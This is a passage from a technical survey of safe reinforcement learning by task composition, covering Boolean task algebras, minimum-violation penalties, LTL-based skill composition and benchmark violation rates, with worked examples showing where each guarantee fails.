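The correction is an additional function to learn, and it depends on the weight $b$ as well as on the state and action. Hunt and colleagues train one for each pair of policies, so a library of ten tasks needs 45 corrections, and these cover only mixtures of two tasks. The theorem extends to larger mixtures, but they expect the correction to be harder to estimate and suggest that GPI may then be more practical. They also tried learning the correction only for $b = \frac12$ and multiplying it by $4b(1-b)$ for other weights. This did almost as well as the full correction in most of their tests.

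Their main tests have the same structure as the two doors. One place gives a reward of 1 on the first task only, another gives 1 on the second task only, and a third gives 0.75 on both. In a grid world, a simulated point mass and a jointed arm, agents using averaging or GPI mostly went to a place rewarded on only one task, while the corrected agent found the one rewarded on both. With a four-legged "ant", GPI and the corrected agent both succeeded, but averaging did not. When two tasks were completely incompatible, averaging left the ant stuck between their goals.

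GPI fails for a different reason. It never overestimates, and Hunt and colleagues prove that this still holds with entropy regularisation. With two doors it chooses correctly, because it calculates that each stored policy would earn 5 behind door one. But if door two were at the end of a long corridor, both stored policies would turn back after the first step, so GPI's estimates would never include the 6.

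The corrected agent is optimal for the combined reward, so enough task reward can still outweigh harm. With a penalty of 100 and a low temperature, the agent would stay off the bridge, but a task reward of 6 per attempt would bring it back. Designers can counter this by changing $b$ without retraining. For goal B with a hazard penalty of 100, setting $b$ to 1/11 makes the penalty ten times heavier relative to the task. The designers would have to know the scale of the goal, and the agent would need a value function for goal B and a correction for its pairing with the safety task.

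### Bounds from both sides

Averages and soft maxima are two of many ways to combine rewards. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) studies the general case, where the new reward is some function $F$ of the known rewards and the agent applies the same $F$ to the known best values. The results cover random outcomes and rewards at any step, with or without entropy regularisation.

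They identify two classes of functions. In the first, $F$ is convex, $F(x+y) \le F(x)+F(y)$, $F(\gamma x) \le \gamma F(x)$, and applying $F$ to the maximum over actions never gives more than the maximum of $F$. The best value $\tilde Q$ for the new task then satisfies

$$F(Q) \le \tilde Q \le F(Q) + C$$

In the second class, $F$ is concave and the other conditions are reversed, which gives

$$F(Q) - \hat C \le \tilde Q \le F(Q)$$

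In both cases the agent gets one side without further training:

| New reward | Bound available at once |
|---|---|
| Highest of the rewards ("or") | $\tilde Q \ge \max_k Q_k$ |
| Lowest of the rewards ("and") | $\tilde Q \le \min_k Q_k$ |
| Negative of a reward ("not") | $\tilde Q \ge -Q$ |
| Average of the rewards | $\tilde Q \le$ average of the $Q_k$ |

The other side needs $C$ or $\hat C$, each of which is the best value function of an auxiliary task that the agent would have to learn. For the second class, that task's reward is

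$$F(Q(s,a)) - F(r(s,a)) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_{a'}F(Q(s',a'))$$

which measures how far the combined values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. In the two-door example without regularisation or discounting, this is 10 − 0 − 5 = 5 at door one and 0 everywhere else. The value of door one is therefore between 5 and 10, and the value of door two is exactly 6. An agent can avoid learning $\hat C$ by dividing the largest auxiliary reward by 1 − γ, but for γ = 0.99 an error of 5 then becomes 500.

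The regret bound again sums $\hat C$ along the path of the agent that acts on $F(Q)$. In the two-door example, the bound is 5, while the true loss is 1.

Safety requires a lower bound on how well the agent will do, but most of the bounds available without further training, including those for "and" and the average, are upper bounds. "And" takes the lowest of the rewards, which has the advantage that no task reward can offset the penalty for a harmful step. Suppose the safety task gives a reward of 100 for each safe step and −1,000 in the hazard. The combined reward is then the user's own reward on safe steps, capped at 100, and −1,000 in the hazard, however large the user's reward there.

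The composed values lose this advantage. Suppose the hazard on the short route is a separate state in which the robot receives the −1,000. For goal B, the short route is then worth 71 on the task and 100 + 90 − 100 = 90 on safety, while the long route is worth 40 on the task and 600 on safety. The robot takes the short route because its lower value is 71, compared with 40 for the long route. The short route is worth 71 − 100 = −29 on the combined reward, but the safety rewards for ordinary steps offset the hazard's penalty in the safety value.

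Only the bound for "not" limits harm for arbitrary goals. If designers train a policy to cause as much harm as possible, its expected harm is an upper limit on the expected harm of every policy, whatever goal a user later adds. In the two-route example the limit is 0.1, which doesn't help in choosing a route. The limit is useful where even the most harmful policy can do little harm, because users may then ask for anything.

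Adamczyk and colleagues tested an "or" task in a six-by-six maze, with rewards along the left side in one known task and along the bottom in the other. They used the free lower bound to correct a neural network's estimates while it learned. Adding a penalty to the training loss whenever an estimate broke the bound removed the violations fastest, and fewer violations generally went with higher rewards. Correcting the estimates only when the agent acted left the network's values wrong but still gave high rewards, because either known policy was enough to solve the combined task. The maze had a penalised state that ended the run, but neither reward nor bound violations separately measure how often an agent entered it.

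A further paper, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023), drops the conditions on $F$. It takes any estimate $Q$ of the new task's values, however the agent came by it, and computes the error in the Bellman equation:

$$\Delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the soft maximum of the estimate. The true best value then lies between

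$$r(s,a) + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s') + \frac{\min\Delta}{1-\gamma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s') + \frac{\max\Delta}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

For the averaged values of the two doors, with γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 1, the upper bounds are 4.95 and 5.94. These are the true values, so looking one step ahead corrects the choice. The lower bounds are about −417 and −416. The largest overestimate, at door one, reduces the lower bound for every action in every state, even where the estimate is perfect.

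In a continuous world, the agent can't search all states and actions for the largest and smallest errors. In their experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues instead use the largest and smallest errors in the current batch of training data, which they acknowledge isn't exact. An agent that has learned to avoid hazards will have few examples near them in such a batch, so it could easily miss the errors that matter most for safety.

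## Boolean logic over tasks that end in a goal state

Averaging two value functions only approximates "and". For a narrower class of tasks, *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* computes "and", "or" and "not" exactly, with no further training. In these tasks, a run ends when the agent stops in one of a fixed list of final states, and the tasks differ only in which of those states are desired.

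A safety objective can take this form too. Consider a robot that carries a parcel through a building with a restricted zone. A run can end in four ways:

1. parcel delivered, robot outside the zone
2. parcel delivered, robot inside the zone
3. parcel not delivered, robot outside the zone
4. parcel not delivered, robot inside the zone

The user's goal "parcel delivered" is the set of final states {1, 2}, and the safety objective "outside the restricted zone" is {1, 3}. The robot satisfies both only in state 1, so their conjunction is {1}.

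The theory assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, that every action has one certain outcome, and that there is no discounting. Every task must also give the same reward for each ordinary step. Final states have only two possible rewards, a high one $r_U$ for desired states and a low one $r_\varnothing$ for the rest. The three logical operations then act on the final rewards:

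| Operation | Final reward | Desired set |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ and $M_2$ | $\min(r_1, r_2)$ | states in both sets |
| $M_1$ or $M_2$ | $\max(r_1, r_2)$ | states in either set |
| not $M_1$ | $r_U + r_\varnothing - r_1$ | states outside the set |

### A value for every final state

Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information for these operations. Suppose the robot gets a reward of -1 for each step, 10 for ending in a desired final state and 0 for ending in any other. A west corridor leads to final states 2 and 3, which are two and three steps from the start. An east corridor leads to final states 1 and 4, which are eight and five steps away.

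The west corridor has a value of 8 for "parcel delivered", because the robot can stop in state 2, and a value of 7 for "outside the zone", because it can stop in state 3. The east corridor has a value of 2 for both tasks. Taking the lower value for each corridor gives 7 for west and 2 for east, so the robot goes west, even though no final state there satisfies both tasks. This happens because an ordinary value reflects only the best final state for one task, and the two tasks have different best states here.

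An *extended value function* $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then heads for the final state $g$. The agent learns this function by training on each $g$ in turn, with a large penalty for stopping anywhere else. The penalty is $(r_{\text{MIN}} - r_{\text{MAX}})D$, where $D$ is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between two states. This closely resembles the Minmax penalty with a controllability of 1. That value fits a deterministic world, where a fixed policy either reaches $g$ or doesn't. As with the Minmax penalty, the range of rewards has to include zero.

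At the start, the robot's extended values for the first step towards each final state are:

| Final state | Steps | Delivered {1, 2} | Outside {1, 3} | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The robot takes the lower value in each row and then heads for state 1, the final state with the highest result. Averaging would send it to state 2, inside the restricted zone, because the average gives half the final reward to states that satisfy only one of the tasks.

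The rule for "or" takes the higher value in each row. The rule for "not" is a reflection, which needs two additional value functions, one for the *universal task*, where every final state is desired, and one for the *empty task*, where none is:

$$\bar Q_{\neg M} = \bar Q_U + \bar Q_\varnothing - \bar Q_M$$

These rules are exact because the best route to a given final state is the same for every task. All tasks give the same step rewards, and the penalty stops the agent from ending the run elsewhere. For every final state within reach, the value therefore splits into two parts:

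$$\bar Q_M(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_M(g)$$

$G$ is the sum of the step rewards along the route, and only the final reward $r_M(g)$ depends on the task. The lower of $G + r_1$ and $G + r_2$ is $G + \min(r_1, r_2)$, which is the value for the combined task. The same argument works for the maximum. The reflection adds $G$ twice and subtracts it once, which leaves one $G$. If a final state cannot be reached, its value is the same for every task, so all three rules leave it unchanged.

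This argument would not hold with discounting. An agent can shrink the penalty from a negative final reward by arriving later, so its best route to a state could depend on whether that state is desired.

Choosing the highest value over all final states is GPI with one stored policy for each final state. GPI is optimal here because, in a deterministic world, the best way to reach a set of final states is to head for one of them, and the library contains the best policy for each.

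The paper also tests the method with neural networks, in the kind of video game where averaging had trouble with blue squares. An agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything with exactly one of the two properties.

### What the theorem guarantees about safety

The theorem guarantees the highest possible total reward on the combined task. Whether the robot also stops in a desired state depends on the gap between the two final rewards. If the high reward were 5 instead of 10, state 1 would be worth −3 and state 2 would still be worth −2, so the robot would stop inside the zone.

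Designers still have to choose a large enough penalty, but they can do so once for all later goals because users choose only a set of final states and can't change any reward. A gap larger than the total reward lost along the longest route is enough if the robot can reach at least one desired state.

A conflict between the user's goal and the safety objective is a bigger problem. If the user asks for {2}, its conjunction with the safety objective {1, 3} is empty, so every final state has the low reward. The robot then stops in the nearest one, state 2, which the safety objective forbids. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) describes the same behaviour in a simulated robot that packs objects into a bin. Given a contradictory task, that robot heads for any final state, since all are equally undesirable.

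The designers can make the system check for an empty set before the robot moves. They can also give unsafe states a much lower reward, because "and" and "or" remain exact when final rewards take more than two values. Suppose the safety objective gives −100 for stopping inside the zone and 10 for stopping outside. If a user wants {2}, taking the lower of the safety and user rewards for each state gives 0 for states 1 and 3 and −100 for states 2 and 4. The values for states 1 to 4 are then −8, −102, −3 and −105, so the robot stops in state 3, outside the zone.

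It would do so even if the user offered a million for state 2, because "and" always takes the lower reward. Taking the lower of two ordinary values lost this advantage, but taking the lower of two extended values keeps it. A user could still defeat the safety objective by giving every safe final state a reward below −100, so the system needs a lower limit on users' final rewards but no upper limit.

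When the final reward can take more than two values, "not" loses some of its usual meaning. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 10, a task and its negation both give a reward of 5 to the same state. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) develops the more general algebra for such tasks.

### Where the robot stops and what it passes through

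All these guarantees concern only the state where the robot stops. Suppose the eight-step route to state 1 runs through the restricted zone, and a route around the zone takes eleven steps. The robot takes the shorter route, delivers the parcel and stops outside the zone, so it satisfies "parcel delivered and outside the restricted zone". The safety objective can't add a penalty for crossing the zone, because all tasks must give the same step rewards.

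In the paper's navigation tests, the agent also moves freely over goal positions, and a run ends only when it chooses a "stay" action. To keep a robot out of the zone along the way, designers must add something, such as a record of past violations in the state.

An "arbitrary later goal" here therefore means any subset of the listed final states, and no other reward. Four final states allow 16 such goals, and 40 allow about a trillion, as Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022) point out in *Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition*. None of these goals can specify that the robot should move gently, visit one room before another or value speed more than usual. Goal B is also excluded, because it changes the penalty for each step. The list also omits any final state that the agent never encountered in training.

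The user also has to communicate the set of desired final states. In the 2022 method, the agent infers this set from the final rewards it receives, then looks for a logical expression that builds it from tasks the agent already knows. If it finds none, it learns a new value function. But the agent discovers whether a final state is desired only by stopping there, so it would have to end in a dangerous state to learn that the state is dangerous. Designers would therefore have to supply the safety objective's set directly.

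### Two value functions are enough

To cover every subset of $n$ final states, the original method learns the universal task, the empty task and about $\log_2 n$ base tasks. Two base tasks are enough for four final states. For the parcel robot, these could be "delivered" and "outside".

In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove that the base tasks are redundant. For any final state, a task's extended value is the same as in the universal task if that state is desired, and the same as in the empty task otherwise.

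The agent can therefore apply the logical operations to the sets and then look up the values. For the parcel robot, the universal task gives the four final states the values 2, 8, 7 and 5, and the empty task gives them −8, −2, −3 and −5. For the set {1}, the robot takes the first value from the universal task and the other three from the empty task, which gives 2, −2, −3 and −5, as before.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues had noted this structure in earlier work, and Nangue Tasse proves that a single extended value function is enough if the agent knows the new task's final rewards. In the example, the universal and empty values differ by 10 in every row, so the robot could calculate one set from the other. The agent's storage needs still grow with the number of final states, because each extended value function has an entry for every final state.

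Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the methods in grids of 4, 8 and 16 goals. With enough training, both methods found the best policies, but the agent with two value functions needed fewer training episodes per function. In the video game, base tasks needed fewer training steps per function but more in total, and the final returns were similar. Additional base tasks also brought no benefit in an office grid or in Safety Gym. These results support the theorem's main practical implication, that learning more tasks takes more training without adding ability.

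### When outcomes are partly random

When actions have random outcomes, an agent can't be sure of reaching the final state it picks. Extended values then fail in the same way as the "or" rule for ordinary values did with the purple and blue states, because the agent compares actions by their chance of reaching one particular state. In a small example by Nangue Tasse, the agent rejects an action that always ends in one of two desired states and chooses one that ends in an undesired state 20% of the time.

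More base tasks may not solve the problem. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a world in which every non-empty set of desired states has a different best action. It has one starting state, $n$ final states and an action for each set $A$ of final states. The action for $A$ leads to each member of $A$ with equal probability and costs $0.5/|A|^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of states in the set. (The paper prints this cost as a positive reward, but its proof subtracts it.) A desired final state is worth 1 and any other 0, so the expected return is

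$$\frac{|A \cap \mathcal G^+|}{|A|} - \frac{0.5}{|A|^2}$$

where $\mathcal G^+$ is the set of desired states. The fraction on the left is the chance of stopping in one of them. With four final states, some of the returns are:

| Action's set | Cost | Return if {1} is desired | Return if {1, 2} is desired |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.611 |
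| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.031 | 0.219 | 0.469 |

An action whose set is too small succeeds every time but incurs a larger penalty than necessary. One whose set is too large incurs a smaller penalty but sometimes leads to an undesired state, and the penalties are small enough that this loss always outweighs the reduction. The best action is therefore always the one whose set matches the desired set exactly. With $n$ final states there are $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, so four final states require 15 different actions and 40 require about a trillion.

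Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method that takes a maximum or a weighted average over a small number of value functions can be optimal in every random world. Their example does not establish this for averages, because averaging can find the best action for every desired set in that world. There are $n$ tasks with a single desired state, and the method averages the ordinary value functions of those whose state is in the desired set. For {1, 2}, the average is 0 for the action {1}, 0.375 for {1, 2}, 0.278 for {1, 2, 3} and 0.219 for all four, so the agent correctly chooses {1, 2}. Averaging works here because the run ends after one action. When the agent has later choices to make, averaging can lead it to choose the wrong action, as in the example with the two doors.

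Nangue Tasse and colleagues' 2022 extension offers an approximate guarantee for random worlds, this time with discounting. As Nangue Tasse restates it, the composed policy loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big((I_{\text{new}} + I_{\text{many}})\,R_\Delta + \varepsilon\Big)$$

compared with the best policy. $R_\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and ε is the approximation error. $I_{\text{new}}$ is 0 if the task is a logical combination of tasks the agent has learned, and 1 otherwise. $I_{\text{many}}$ is 0 if the task has only one desired final state, and 1 otherwise.

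For a task with two or more desired states, the bound is therefore at least $2R_\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can lose more than $R_\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, because every reward lies between the lowest and the highest, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for these tasks, including "outside the restricted zone" on its own. For a single desired state, such as the conjunction {1}, the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same as in the first GPI theorem. Even this bound limits only lost reward and doesn't limit the chance of stopping in the wrong state.

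### Tests with slipping robots

Experiments suggest that mild randomness often does little damage. In the original paper's four-room grid, agents whose moves sometimes slipped in the wrong direction still followed policies identical or very close to the best ones.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this more thoroughly, with slip probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They retrained the value functions at each level and composed them for up to 682 goal sets. Both the original method and the version with two value functions stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare. As slips became more frequent, both fell below it, and the original method fell further.

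The difference was largest for tasks whose logical expressions contained many "not"s. With 16 goals, a slip probability of 0.5 and a reward of 2 for reaching a goal, the two-function method earned 0.2 more on average when few of the terms were negated and 2.3 more when nearly all were, although the second group had only seven cases. Negation probably widened the difference because each reflection combines three learned functions, whose errors can add up, whereas the error of a minimum or maximum is no larger than the largest error among its inputs. In the video game, where only one of the five tasks used "not", the two methods performed almost equally, and both fell short of the best possible return.

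These tests are less demanding than the counterexamples. Slips affected only the robot's movements, and in Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's grid the "stay" action that ends a run always worked. A robot that slipped could correct its course before stopping. In the counterexamples, one unlucky move ends the run in the wrong state, which is the more serious danger for a safety objective. The researchers also reported average returns, which combine wrong endings with the penalty for longer journeys, so a robot that sometimes stopped in a forbidden state could score as well as one that was only slow.

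## Avoiding hazards along the way in logical task composition

The Boolean task algebra controls only where a run ends, but most people would read "not in the restricted zone" as a ban on ever entering it. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) extends the algebra to cover that meaning.

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a truck that collects waste from residential and commercial areas and takes it to plants that process trash, recycling, hazardous waste or some combination of these. The truck must avoid residential areas while it carries hazardous waste. A residential area can therefore be a destination on one trip and a hazard on the next, so designers can't build a permanent penalty for it into every task. If there are M collection areas and N plants, training one policy for each area and two for each plant, one of which avoids residential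 areas, takes M + 2N policies. Leahy and colleagues need only six: one for each of the five types of area and one for avoiding residential areas. A truck that carries both trash and recycling combines the policies for those two types of plant to find one that processes both.

### Fewest violations, or chosen hazards first

In the model, the robot registers a labelled region when it enters it. A path is *pure* if the only labelled region on it is the destination. When no pure path exists, a *minimum-violation* path reaches the destination through as few other labelled regions as possible. A *prioritized safety* path never enters certain hazards the designers have singled out, and enters as few of the remaining regions as it can.

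A hierarchy of penalties produces these paths. If an ordinary step costs 1, entering an unwanted region costs η and entering a singled-out hazard costs η². Stopping at a destination that doesn't satisfy the task also costs η². The multiplier η must be at least as large as the number of steps in the longest route the robot ever needs, including detours around obstacles. (As printed, the reward formula charges η for ordinary steps too, but the proofs charge it only for entering labelled regions.)

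In the previous section, the parcel robot could reach its destination in eight steps through the zone or in eleven steps around it. Suppose that the reward for arriving is 10 and that no necessary route in the building takes more than 12 steps, so the entry penalty η can be 12. The route through the zone has seven ordinary steps and one entry, for a total of 10 − 7 − 12 = −9. The route around it totals 10 − 11 = −1, so the robot goes around. It would also take any other necessary detour, because the steps on a route that avoids the zone subtract at most 12, and a single entry already subtracts 12.

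Now suppose that the way around leads through two storerooms, which are also labelled regions:

| Route | All regions equally unwanted | Zone singled out as a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Through the zone | −9 | −141 |
| Around it, with no other regions | −1 | −1 |
| Around it, through two storerooms | −23 | −23 |

Under the minimum-violation rule, the robot drives through the zone, because that route makes one entry and the route through the storerooms makes two. If the designers single out the zone, entering it carries a penalty of 144 and the robot goes through the storerooms. Even a route that entered a new storeroom at each of its 12 steps would have a total penalty of no more than 144.

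Leahy and colleagues prove that the best policy under these penalties takes a pure path if one exists and a minimum-violation path otherwise. They also prove that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" preserve the minimum-violation property. As in the original algebra, the tasks differ only in their final rewards, because the penalty for entering a region on the way to a given destination is the same in every task.

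Singling out a hazard breaks this pattern, because entering the zone now carries a larger penalty under "not in the zone" than under "parcel delivered". The rule for "not" no longer works, and designers have to train a separate value function for each hazard. The rule for "and" still works with one hazard, because the hazard task's penalties are never smaller than the other task's. For any destination that satisfies both tasks, the lower of the two values is therefore the hazard task's.

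### Where the guarantee stops

With two hazards, the robot can get stuck. Suppose three corridors lead from a junction to the destination. One goes through hazard C, an equally long one through hazard D, and a much longer one through a harmless storeroom. The value function for "not C" is based on the best route that avoids C, which goes through D, and the one for "not D" is based on the route through C. Neither is based on the storeroom route. Whichever corridor the robot enters, the lower of the two values favours turning back, so it moves back and forth at the junction forever.

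Leahy and colleagues call this "chattering" and built a grid in which it happens. The chattering disappeared when they trained a single value function for "neither C nor D". Another remedy is to store additional routes for each destination, but covering every case requires a route for each subset of the labelled regions. The guarantee for singled-out hazards therefore covers only the hazards and combinations that the designers prepared for before training.

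A robot may also have no route that avoids the hazard zone. Under the minimum-violation rule it then enters the zone, because the penalty is smaller than for stopping in the wrong place. Singling out the zone doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the example, driving through the zone has a value of −141, while stopping anywhere else has a value of −144 or lower, so the robot still drives through. The theorem on combining tasks excludes this case. Designers who would rather have the robot give up must penalize entering the hazard more than stopping in the wrong place.

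Few designers will know η, because it depends on every route in the environment. Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating it or choosing a very large number, which slows learning. If the number is too small, the robot may still enter the zone. With η = 3, the route through the zone is worth 0 and the robot takes it. The proofs also assume deterministic dynamics. If a robot passing beside the zone had a 0.01 chance of slipping into it, an η of 12 would add only 0.12 to that route's expected penalty, which isn't enough to justify even one extra step.

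In the grid experiments, an exact algorithm computed the values, so the theorems applied directly and the robot took the predicted paths. The paper also tests neural networks in a video game with image observations, where the agent collected square objects while avoiding purple ones, and in a physics simulation with continuous movements. Since an agent can't compare infinitely many movements, the physics agent chose between those proposed by the stored policies. For both tests, the paper shows example runs by the best of several trained agents but gives no violation rates. The physics agent had also trained for another million steps on the layout used in the demonstration. The results show that neural networks can learn this behaviour, but they give little evidence of how often the networks fail.

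### Tasks with an order in time

A user may also want things done in a certain order, which a set of final states can't express. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can. Its formulas consist of propositions that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at a", joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time. F p means that p is true at some point, G p that it is always true, and p U q that p stays true until q becomes true. "Reach a, then reach c, and always avoid b" becomes

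$$F(a \wedge F c) \wedge G\,\neg b$$

Standard software translates such a formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress. This formula needs four states: "nothing reached", "a reached", "finished" and "failed". Entering b moves the automaton permanently to "failed". Adding the automaton's state to the robot's own gives an ordinary MDP, in which the best action at a place can depend on whether the robot has already visited a. For tasks that never end, such as patrolling, researchers use a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

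Designers can attach "always avoid b" to whatever formula a user supplies, and the user has no reward to inflate. But the usual objective maximises the probability of satisfying the whole formula, which isn't the same as minimising harm. Suppose the short route in the two-route example were the only way to the goal. Taking it satisfies "reach the goal and never enter the hazard" with probability 0.9, while staying put never satisfies it. The best policy therefore takes the route, and ends in the hazard one time in ten. If every route to the goal passes through the hazard, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0, and the objective doesn't favour staying put over driving into the hazard.

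### Planning over learned skills

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) combines the Boolean algebra with an automaton. In its running example, a simulated robot must go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. A robot that has learned only "go to a button" will cross any blue region on its way. The method therefore adds to the state a record of which propositions have changed since the skill began. Reaching the button without crossing blue and reaching it after crossing blue then count as different final states, which can be separated using the Boolean rules. For a new formula, the agent plans over the automaton, works out which combination of skills each stage requires and acts without further training.

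They prove that the agent completes the task and respects its constraints, provided the world is deterministic and the robot can reach what each stage requires. Further training can shorten its route. The proof assumes optimal skills, so it doesn't cover errors by the neural networks that learned the skills in their video game and robot simulation. They report near-optimal behaviour in both.

Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy (2024), in *Comp-LTL*, plan over a map of the environment instead. They train minimum-violation policies and work out which neighbouring region each policy would enter next. If they can't tell, for example because two regions labelled a are equally close, they delete that option from the map. A planner then searches the map and the automaton together for a sequence of policies that satisfies the formula. This should prevent a minimum-violation policy from entering a forbidden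 region b when the only way to a leads through it. The map shows that the policy for a would enter b, so the planner finds no acceptable sequence and the robot doesn't start moving.

Bergeron and colleagues sketch a proof that every plan found in this way satisfies the formula if the policies follow minimum-violation paths. The deletions can remove valid plans, so the planner may fail on a task that is possible. In a test with four formulas in the video game, the robot satisfied all four and collected no unwanted objects. With policies from the original Boolean algebra it collected one, and an agent trained separately for each formula collected three. Planning for a new formula took less than 0.06 seconds, whereas training a separate agent took between 22 minutes and 8.5 hours. Four formulas are too few for a useful estimate of the violation rate.

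Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, train two policies for each destination: a direct policy that takes the shortest route and a safe policy that avoids all other labelled regions. An algorithm combines them before deployment by following the direct policy from every state and substituting the safe policy's action wherever the next step would break the safety condition. In a grid of nine rooms, the combined policy took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the safe policy and 25 for the shortest safe route.

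The algorithm checks the policy that the robot will run, so it comes closer than the other methods to a guarantee for the executed policy. But it requires a small, static, deterministic world and a safe policy without dead ends. A switch at the last step also comes too late for a robot that can't stop in time, like the car approaching a pedestrian in Thomas and colleagues' example. For "and", the method adds the values of the two tasks, which ranks actions exactly as averaging does, so the robot can make the same mistake as the agent with the two doors. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the safe policy doesn't learn to avoid a region connected to the destination. Their claim that the robot never violates safety rules is therefore too strong.

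### Learning to treat hazards as hard limits

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains an agent for one formula at a time, so it is not zero-shot. The agent learns both the task value and the lowest safety margin it can expect on the rest of the run, where a negative margin means a violation. Among the actions with a positive expected margin, it takes the one with the highest task value.

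The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable step sizes, the learned values converge to the optimal ones. According to the paper, the final policy then never violates the safety condition if violations can be avoided. This guarantee holds only at the optimum, so it doesn't cover the agent during training. It also requires deterministic outcomes, because the limit applies to an expected margin. For example, an action that leads to a margin of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise has an expected margin of 0.8, so the agent may take it despite a 10% chance of a violation.

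In experiments where the task was to reach a goal and always avoid an obstacle, a point mass succeeded in 100% of runs, a quadcopter in 95% and a four-legged robot in 85%. With an earlier method that subtracted 1,000 for each unsafe step, the rates were 0%, 15% and 9%. On an endless loop with an obstacle, the new method succeeded in 63% to 83% of runs. These rates count unfinished tasks as failures, so they don't measure how often the robots entered an obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a robot arm to visit three targets in a cabinet without touching the walls or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. They then used the policy on a real arm.

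In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) apply a similar constraint to formulas the agent has never seen. Their method, GenZ-LTL, uses the automaton to split a formula into subgoals, each with one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid. A single policy learns to handle any such subgoal. During training, a state-dependent multiplier penalises the worst violation expected on the rest of the run. Where the sensors allow it, the method merges the readings for everything the agent must avoid into one. The policy's input then doesn't depend on whether a hazard is blue or green, so a new combination of hazards resembles those seen in training. If a subgoal takes too long, the agent tries another one while still avoiding the same hazards.

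An agent that works on one subgoal at a time can make later subgoals impossible to reach. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, give the example of a robot that reaches its first target by entering a room that locks behind it, and so cannot reach the second. The same problem can compromise safety, for example if the only way out of the room leads through a hazard. Their policy takes the whole sequence of subgoals into account, and they report that it outperforms earlier methods. However, *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) points out that DeepLTL, an earlier method that also plans whole sequences, must build the entire automaton and list all its accepting paths, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Neither GenZ-LTL nor the method of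 Jackermeier and colleagues comes with a proof that the learned policy is safe.

### How often the learned policies break the rules

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available comparison, testing GenZ-LTL and four other methods. LTL2Action gives the policy the structure of the formula, and RAD-embeddings gives it a compressed form of the automaton. GCRL-LTL uses a rule of thumb to choose a sequence of subgoals, and DeepLTL gives the policy the whole sequence. The table shows results for a simulated robot moving among coloured regions, and each average covers 500 runs. "Familiar" formulas come from the same distribution as the training formulas.

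| Method | Familiar formulas: success / violation | Unseen formulas: success / violation | Endless patrol: violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% / 21% | 4% / 40% | not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% / 9% | 63% / 11% | 46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% / 6% | 69% / 15% | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 84% / 9% | 71% / 13% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 1% | 96% / 1% | 4% |

In the remaining runs, the robot ran out of time without breaking a rule. GenZ-LTL is the only one of the five that treats hazards as explicit constraints during training, and its violation rate hardly rose on unseen formulas. On a simulated robot arm, it succeeded in nearly every run with unseen formulas and had almost no violations. GenZ-LTL and the benchmark come from the same team, which is one reason for caution.

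Guo and colleagues also placed several robots in the same space, each using a policy trained for a single robot. GenZ-LTL broke a safety rule in 1% to 6% of runs on tasks that end and in 6% to 8% on endless tasks. DeepLTL's rate reached 48% on one endless task. The benchmark didn't count collisions between robots.

On the endless tasks, even the best of these results is far from "always avoid b". The formula requires the robot to avoid b forever, but the tests can only run for a finite time. If every period as long as the test carried the same 4% risk, the robot would have an even chance of entering a forbidden region within 17 periods.

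## Computing a safe set once and filtering every later policy

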